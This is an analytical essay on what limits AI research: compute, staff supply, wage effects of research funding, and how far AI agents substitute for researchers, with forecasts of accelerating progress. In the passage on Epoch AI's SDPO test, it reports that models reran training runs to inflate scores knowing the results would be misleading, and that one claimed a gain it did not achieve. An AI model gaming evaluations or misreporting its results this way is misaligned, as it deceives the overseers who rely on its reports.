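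The five interviewees also named kinds of work that compute does not limit much. One said that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little further training, is limited more by a shortage of talent. Small experiments usually take longer to code than to run. Another interviewee said that robotics lacks real-world data, and that more programmers couldn't collect it much faster. Forethought found all five through its authors' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

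The closest thing to an update is a larger set of interviews from August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, out of 182 invited. The subject was again what could stop AI systems from taking over AI research. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. But one scientist at a frontier laboratory talked about the present, and called human time "a very key constraint on progress".

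### Whether the difference is in the people or the date

Academic and industry respondents to the CSET survey gave similar answers and reported similar amounts of chip time, so the survey doesn't support the idea that academics are short of people and companies are short of chips. Only 120 industry respondents completed the survey, though. CSET found them through LinkedIn, by looking for AI job titles or technical jobs at 46 start-ups, so it probably reached few people who trained frontier models.

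The amount of compute people use distinguishes the two groups better than their employer does. In 2022, heavy users already worried about compute much as the laboratory employees did in 2024, and hardly anyone uses more compute than a frontier laboratory. Both groups, then, plausibly described their own situation correctly.

Researchers also adapt to having little compute. One CSET respondent deliberately chose projects that a lack of compute or data would not block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" like this. Someone who works this way will rarely abandon a project for lack of compute, but might do quite different research with a thousand more chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) at a time, and 85% had no budget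 for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. The CSET results are therefore a poor guide to what more compute would do for academic research, even if respondents described their current projects accurately.

The effect of the date is harder to judge because nobody appears to have published a survey from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the CSET or AI Impacts questions. We therefore can't tell whether academics who would have hired first in 2022 would now buy chips. Field and colleagues don't report whether laboratory employees mentioned compute more often than academics did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no public answer to how far compute limits frontier research. The simplest way to find out would be to ask a few hundred employees of frontier laboratories how they would spend a doubled budget.

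### What AI companies spend

Company accounts cover the organisations that the surveys mostly missed. Epoch AI worked out how three AI companies divided their spending in 2025. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports and could not separate staff costs from other costs.

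| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on all its staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. OpenAI's accounts are less detailed but fit the same pattern. According to TechSpot, its research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing infrastructure.

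Anthropic's own figures have since replaced the press reports. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate was 70%.

Anthropic appears to have spent almost twice as much on research compute as on its whole staff in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.9 billion of compute went to training, research and internal use. Personnel cost about $3.1 billion, judging by the quarterly figures in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

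But those personnel costs leave out a large part of what employees earned. Anthropic pays its staff partly in restricted shares, and accounting rules kept these out of its expenses until it went public. If it had gone public on June 30, it would have had to add $2.9 billion to its expenses at once, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Adding all of that to personnel costs for the first half of 2026 would bring them to $6 billion, about the same as research compute, but employees may have earned some of the shares in earlier years. The true ratio of research compute to staff costs is probably between one and two, well below the ratios at MiniMax and Z.ai.

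Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10%. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' research compute spending from their share prospectuses. To estimate the cost of the final training runs, they estimated how many operations it took to train the models each company released and multiplied by the likely price of chip time.

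The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the figure to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on other things, such as experiments, generating training data and models they never released. They could have used many of the same chips for larger final training runs. Their choice suggests they expected to learn more from additional experiments, which fits the interviewees' concern with running time. Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax spent a higher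 share of its compute on final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### What a spending share says about scarcity

An input's share of spending depends on both how much a company buys and the price, so a large share doesn't by itself show a shortage. Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on compute and $100 million on staff, has chosen the best mix at current prices, and has a σ of 1. One percent more compute then raises its research effort by 0.67%, and one percent more staff raises it by 0.33%. But the extra compute costs $2 million and the extra staff $1 million, so another dollar adds the same research effort either way, and compute is no scarcer than staff despite its larger share.

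Compute is scarce in a stronger sense when a company wants more at the going price and can't get it. Such a shortage can reduce compute's share of spending. If the same laboratory wanted $300 million of chips but could get only $200 million, compute would fall from three-quarters of its intended budget to two-thirds of its actual one. Changes in the share over time are also ambiguous, because their meaning depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and the estimates lie on both sides.

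Unmet demand and high prices for urgent orders are better signs of scarcity. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has reasons to emphasise unmet demand, but Anthropic also paid extra to get compute quickly. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In 2026 that was not enough, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026).

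This shortage began with demand from customers, not researchers. However, Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute and doesn't disclose how it allocates that compute, so outsiders can't tell how many experiments were delayed.

Laboratories are also paying more for people. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, while its quarterly personnel costs rose 3.5-fold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The average cost per employee therefore rose by roughly 30%. Nearly two-thirds of the latest quarter's personnel cost was stock, so some of the increase may reflect the company's higher valuation. The rest would be consistent with a shortage of skilled people, even at a company short of chips.

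## How fast the supply of engineers and researchers can grow

Rising pay at AI companies is an example of a general problem with spending more on research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, writes spending on research staff as

*E* = *N* × *w*

where *N* is the number of scientists and engineers and *w* is their average wage. If *N* can't change for the moment, a government that doubles *E* only doubles *w*, and no extra research gets done. A single company rarely runs into this limit, because it can hire people away from other companies. The field as a whole can't do that.

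### Research money and researchers' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American wage data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and in the short run higher pay hardly changes the number of scientists. Between 1980 and 1984, during the US military buildup, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to GDP. According to Romer's summary, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, it bought only about 4.5% more of their work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

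Engineers' pay rose mainly in the specialties that received government research money. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did little defence work and missed out on the increases, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on American research subsidies. This makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers. But companies without government contracts had to match the higher wages if they employed the same kinds of specialist. Goolsbee therefore argued that public research crowds out private research.

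The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, disagrees with Goolsbee. Its *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) cites a study in which each extra dollar of public research led companies to spend another 27 cents of their own. This doesn't refute Goolsbee, because companies would also spend more if they paid the same researchers higher wages.

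*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies. Increases outside defence led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with an estimated return of 140 to 210%. The supply of engineers and researchers therefore seems to grow eventually, and the disagreement is partly about how soon. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) compares two ways of valuing an extra $30 billion a year. The method that allows the number of researchers to rise quickly gives larger gains at first and smaller ones later. After about ten years, both methods put the gain in output per person at about 0.1%.

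AI research spends a larger share of its money on equipment than the research Goolsbee studied. Romer considered the objection that extra money could buy equipment instead of people, and replied that equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending. Frontier AI laboratories, however, spend at least as much on research compute as on staff. They can therefore turn money into research without hiring anyone, as long as chips are for sale and more experiments can make up for fewer researchers.

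### The doubling of the health research budget

A second case is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Congress doubled the NIH budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Biomedical research costs rose 3 to 4% a year over that period, so the doubled budget bought perhaps two-thirds more research.

Universities used the money to build laboratories and take on graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, many of them from abroad, so the supply of junior scientists grew. But the NIH budget no longer grew quickly after 2003, while the new scientists kept applying for grants of their own. The share of applications that NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

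When training takes years, people who enter a field during a boom may finish after it has ended. Romer describes something similar in the early 1990s, when American universities awarded more and more science doctorates while graduates' job prospects got worse. Students who start AI degrees because of today's salaries face the same risk.

### Training and migration

A doctorate takes four to eight years after a first degree, so even if demand draws many more students into a field, they take years to reach laboratories. Student numbers can also respond weakly to demand. American universities awarded about as many undergraduate degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981, and the same was true of computer science, although personal computers and the internet were spreading.

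Romer puts much of the blame on universities, which had little reason to expand their science departments when demand for scientists rose. Harsh grading kept student numbers down. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Students also had little information about pay. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for application materials, and none supplied the distribution of their graduates' salaries.

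Foreign students responded much more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates awarded in the United States in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year to 19,000. US citizens accounted for about 2,000 of the increase and foreigners for 4,500. By 1993, 39% of people in the country with a computer science doctorate were born abroad.

Migration rules can limit the supply of researchers faster than education policy can raise it. Most American companies bring in foreign specialists on H-1B visas, which Congress caps at 85,000 new ones a year. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the country, initially for 12 months. The government then changed the visa lottery for 2026 to favour better-paid jobs. The fee is small next to a researcher's annual pay at a frontier laboratory, but a start-up or a university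 may be unable to afford it. The changes could therefore reduce the number of specialists who come and steer more of them towards the largest companies.

### Know-how and the cost of new staff

Some skills are hard to learn outside a frontier laboratory. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together takes practice, and so does spotting early that an expensive training run is going wrong. An academic with only a few chips can't practise either. Laboratories also keep many of their methods secret, so newcomers can't learn them from published papers.

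The laboratories are therefore the main places where people learn this kind of work, but they are hiring fewer beginners in proportion to their size. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the junior share of technical hires fell as the company used more AI agents. That share fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

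Judging by its headcount and share of technical staff, Anthropic added about 1,800 technical employees in the year to September 2026. If 9% were juniors, that would be about 160 people, compared with nearly 500 at the old rate. Experienced engineers from other industries can also learn on the job, so these figures understate how many people the company trains. But beginners may now learn less from their colleagues. Anthropic has found that staff ask its model Claude first when they have questions, and some report fewer chances to mentor junior colleagues.

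New employees also take up existing employees' time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Suppose a team of ten hires five people at once. For three months, each newcomer works at a third of normal speed and takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. During that time, the team does the work of about 10.4 people (10 − 1.25 + 1.67), so 50% more staff produce only 4% more work. If each newcomer needs half of a colleague's time, the team's output falls to that of about 9.2 people.

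Coordination also gets harder as a team grows. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so growing from 10 people to 27 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 351. Managers can divide a large team into groups that rarely need to talk to each other, but some work doesn't divide well.

The burden of training newcomers is temporary, so it matters less for a research programme lasting years than for a project that is already late. But a company that keeps growing quickly always has more newcomers to train. Anthropic has grown so quickly that at least 63% of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than a year.

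### How fast the laboratories have grown

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reports about 2,300 at the end of 2025. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* covers headcount growth at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, and Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives OpenAI's headcount target for 2026.

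| Company and period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, during 2023 | 85 | 300 | 3.5-fold |
| OpenAI, from February 2023 to later that year | 375 | 770 | 2.1-fold |
| Anthropic, during 2025 | 940 | 2,300 | 2.4-fold |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 2,300 | 5,300 | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI, plan for the end of 2026 | 4,500 | 8,000 | 1.8-fold |

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic grew at a rate that would triple its staff in a year. OpenAI's plan to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees requires about 12 hires a day. At that pace the expansion would take nearly ten months, which is roughly a doubling each year.

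Longer-run estimates are similar. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates yearly growth of 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for Google DeepMind. Counts based on press reports give 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic.

Staff counts are only roughly comparable between companies. Epoch AI, which collects them, points out that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside its AI division. Companies also differ in how much work they send to contractors.

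Growth in total headcount also overstates growth in research staff. Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements and found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The technical share of Anthropic's workforce fell from 61% to 56% in a year, so technical staff grew about 2.5-fold while total staff grew 2.7-fold. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that technical hiring still rose in absolute terms.

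Computing budgets are growing even faster. Compute spending is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At Anthropic, compute spending per employee is therefore growing by roughly half each year.

### Hiring that moves people and hiring that adds them

A laboratory's headcount grows whether it hires from a rival or brings in someone new to the field, such as a physicist or a graduate it trains, but only the second adds to the total supply of people. A move between laboratories can still speed up progress if the new employer has more chips per researcher or the person brings useful knowledge. It can also slow progress for a while, because the old team loses an experienced member and the new one has to absorb a newcomer.

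Much of the best-known hiring has been of this second kind. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to press reports that summer, Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Meta was building a new laboratory and wanted people who already knew how to train frontier models. Start-ups recruit from the same small group. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says that a large share of Thinking Machines Lab's staff at launch had come from OpenAI. It also expects "garden leave" to delay such moves, because people who resign are paid for a period in which they can't start a new job.

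High pay now extends well beyond a few stars. In 2025, OpenAI's British subsidiary recorded £87 million in pay and £168 million in stock for its 110 employees, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. That averages about £2.3 million each, compared with just under £40,000 a year for the median full-time worker in Britain.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much of this money buys extra staff. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the rise in its personnel costs in the year to September 2026 came from more staff and one-fifth from higher cost per person. By contrast, if spending on physicists rose by 11% in the early 1980s, more than half of the increase went into higher pay. But Anthropic could hire from other companies, so its figures are weak evidence of how quickly the whole field can grow. They also leave out some of the pay in restricted shares.

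Pay in stock encourages people to stay until they can sell it. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, about 5,100 of its 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, and 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to estimates in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. Few people had been leaving the company, but that could change because someone with $10 million can afford to retire, start a company or return to a university. Many employees could sell only 10% of their shares at first, and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026, so any wave of departures may not come until 2027.

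### Reasons to expect a less severe shortage

A shortage of staff may matter less if a few people make most of the important advances. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two inventions, and one of them, the transformer, came from a paper with eight authors. If progress depends on a few small teams like this one, a laboratory could do well without doubling its research staff every year.

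However, nobody could have known in advance to hire those eight people. They also built on earlier work, and many engineers later made their invention work in much larger models. If a few exceptional people do matter most, they are even harder to replace, because no university course reliably produces them. That would help explain why Meta offered so much for individuals.

A stronger reason for optimism is that people can retrain. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan came to AI from physics. An experienced programmer or physicist already knows much of the necessary mathematics and engineering, and may become useful in months rather than years. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise, which should help capable people from other fields. AI agents may also reduce the need for extra staff.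 Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly personnel costs excluding stock for the first time.

The leading AI laboratories are growing fast relative to the pool of AI specialists. Anthropic has about 3,000 technical employees. If that number kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 31,000 in about two and a half years, which is as many AI specialists as CSET could identify in the whole United States in 2022. Many more people have entered AI since then, and CSET's list left out most ordinary software engineers. Still, the leading laboratories can't all keep growing at this pace for long by recruiting from one another.

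Students do respond to pay and prospects over longer periods, despite Romer's evidence from the 1980s and 1990s. American universities awarded about 47,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2012 and about 108,000 in 2022, according to the US Department of Education, an increase of about 9% a year. A student who chose the subject in autumn 2025 because of that summer's pay offers will typically graduate in 2029, and one who goes on to a doctorate will finish in the mid-2030s.

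## Whether AI agents can make up for scarce researchers

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. A laboratory with spare chips can start more copies of an agent the same day, whereas researchers take years to train or have to be hired from a rival.

The number of agents a laboratory can run equals the inference compute it reserves for them divided by the compute each one needs. If it reserves 1,000 chips and each chip runs five agents at once, it can run 5,000 agents. If better methods halve the compute per agent, the same chips can run 10,000. But those chips could also run experiments or serve customers, so using agents replaces part of the shortage of researchers with a shortage of chips. Agents also help only with work they can do reliably.

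### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and a November report with the same title give the most detailed figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total includes agents started by other agents, and that it counts hours whether or not the agents finish their work.

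Spending also rose quickly. The September figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and all amounts are based on OpenAI's customer prices.

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

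Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, and $23,000 a day comes to nearly $6 million. At list prices, the heaviest users' agents would therefore cost more than most researchers earn, although OpenAI presumably pays less.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for 5.7 workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. It also describes a poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small and its respondents work for a company that sells agents, but it is unusually direct evidence that agents can replace some engineers.

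OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In response to separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, with compute's share at two-thirds, losing 40% of staff lowers research effort by 16%, and losing 30% of compute lowers it by 21%. If a team would accept either loss to keep its agents, they must raise its research effort by roughly 19 to 27%. That gain is substantial but much smaller than an 11-fold rise in running time. The estimate also depends on staff's guesses about a trade that nobody has had to make.

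### Which research tasks agents complete

Between March and October, the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

The agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar adds that OpenAI's staff found agents weak at planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

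Checking takes up some of the time that agents save. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks that would each take three hours, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures. With a 46% success rate, the researcher spends 50 hours checking and 162 hours redoing work, a total of 212 hours instead of 300. The total is 113 hours with a 79% success rate and 275 hours, which saves little, with a 25% rate. In practice, researchers can also give a failing agent a hint instead of redoing its task. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

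People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers credited colleagues with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

### Whether research has sped up

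In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. However, the company's compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not be the only cause.

OpenAI lists several steps that can hold up research, including designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the infrastructure, catching bugs and adding the result to a main training run. It expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and compute to become a more important limit as other limits ease. Agents have already helped with one bottleneck because they are good at fixing problems with internal research systems. A team that used to hold regular help sessions for such problems has stopped holding them.

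So far, the use of agents has grown much faster than the capability of OpenAI's models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods and models, and most of the work on these models came before agent use surged. Models that OpenAI releases in 2027 will be a better test.

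### Tests of independent research

A laboratory with too few researchers would benefit most from agents that could run whole projects. Ordinary benchmarks provide little evidence of whether agents can do this. METR pointed out in July 2026 that most tests of AI research skills lack a good human comparison and use problems much simpler than those at the frontier. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

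*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a real discovery. Epoch AI chose SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

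Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that used such agents would still need its scarce skilled staff to check every result.

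Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but neither matched the original technique. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it and got the best score of any model, while Claude Fable 5.1 gave up after several failed experiments. Agents therefore had trouble both finding new ideas and carrying out known ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers graded the work and rejected both results.

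The two studies cover only three research problems between them, and laboratories now have stronger models. Both studies also tested agents working alone, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose the ideas and correct mistakes. The results are good evidence that agents couldn't replace researchers in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about how much more a small research staff can do with agents' help.

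### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

If agents help to build better agents, progress could keep speeding up even with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a given time, and *C* is the capability of AI models. Each ε is the elasticity of the first quantity with respect to the second.

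The term ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) measures how past discoveries directly affect new ones. In the Jones model it equals 1 − β, so it is below 1 if ideas are getting harder to find. The other two elasticities describe AI's help with research. Better methods make models more capable, and this added capability speeds up the discovery of new methods, so the formula multiplies the two effects.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, one percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and one percent more capability raises research output by 0.5%. The sum is then 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.9, so efficiency still improves, but its growth rate falls. If better agents raise the effect of capability on research output from 0.5% to 0.7%, the sum becomes 1.06 and the growth rate rises. Even complete automation of research wouldn't guarantee a sum above 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than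 AI's ability to find them.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data by measuring capability in ECI points. They calculate that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Numbers from earlier in the debate give roughly the same threshold. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and if the return to research effort (*r*) is 1, effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady. Effort must therefore grow by ln 2 / 4.5, or about 15%, per point with continuous compounding.

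They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Engineers reported that their productivity had risen roughly fourfold since coding agents appeared, while models improved by 16 points, which gives a gain of about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). At this rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only 48%. If λ and β are both 1 and there are no new staff or chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before.

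The 9% estimate could easily be too high. It relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research productivity. If labour's share is one-third in the Cobb-Douglas formula, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per ECI point.

However, Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising recently, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If research productivity really doubled within 4.5 ECI points, it would meet the threshold. But METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic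 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

### Growth spurts

Even if the sum rises above 1, the result may be only one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, because the elasticities fall once work that agents can't speed up takes most of the time.

In a hypothetical ten-day project, coding takes four days, monitoring and analysis take two, waiting for experiments takes three, and deciding what to try takes one. If agents cut the time for coding, monitoring and analysis to a tenth, the project takes 4.6 days and progress is 2.2 times as fast. If agents then do the same work ten times faster again, the project takes just over four days, a further gain of only 13%. Another large gain would require either agents that could decide what to try or more chips for experiments.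 In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), compares improvements to apples on a tree, which AI can pick only up to a certain height. Agents may quickly make the improvements within their reach, but people have to make the rest until AI gets better.

The paper's examples include Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, which cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An AI system called TTT-Discover later wrote a piece of low-level chip code that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to those of the best human programmers but executed it better. Better execution of known ideas can bring large gains. But each piece of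 code can get only so much faster, so agents that mainly refine existing ideas will eventually need new ones.

### Being able to do the work and having enough agents

In the basic Jones model, enough mediocre researchers can always replace an excellent one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this assumption by dividing research into many tasks that depend on one another. It uses "capability" for the share of research tasks AI can do, and "efficiency" for how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Extra copies of an AI don't help with a task it can't do at all.

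As long as AI labour is abundant enough for people to concentrate on the tasks only they can do, research output relative to a laboratory without AI is

*R*/*L* = [α^(1/σ) × (*X*/*L*)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, *L* is human labour, and *X* is AI labour measured in equivalent researchers. Here σ describes how easily one research task replaces another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The formula gives these results.

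| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to human labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 370 |

Raising AI labour from 10 to 100 times human labour gains a laboratory little when AI can do half the tasks, but raises output sixfold when AI can do 90% of them. If AI labour only equals human labour, output doubles in both cases, because at 90% the same small supply of agents has to cover more tasks.

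Lasting acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures each as a return on research effort, which must be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, acceleration sustains itself 49% of the time, and efficiency is the lower of the two returns 80% of the time. Acceleration never sustains itself when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, but it does 85% of the time when efficiency progress is in the fastest fifth.

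If this is right, the amount of agent labour per chip is more likely to hold progress back than the range of tasks agents can do. In the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues, agents had plenty of compute and still failed. Those tests measured what agents could do in mid-2026, while Tadepalli estimates how quickly that is changing, so the findings need not conflict. He bases his estimate on METR's time horizons, so it will be too high if progress on real research is slower than on METR's tasks. A shortage of experimental compute, which his model leaves out, could also stop acceleration.

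### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" much earlier. The group defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, when the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little change, even the member who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

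Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. METR guessed that about 80% of the increase came from AI, so they conclude that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the Cobb-Douglas formula with labour's share at one-third, staff would have to become about five times as productive to speed up progress that much.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict the date.

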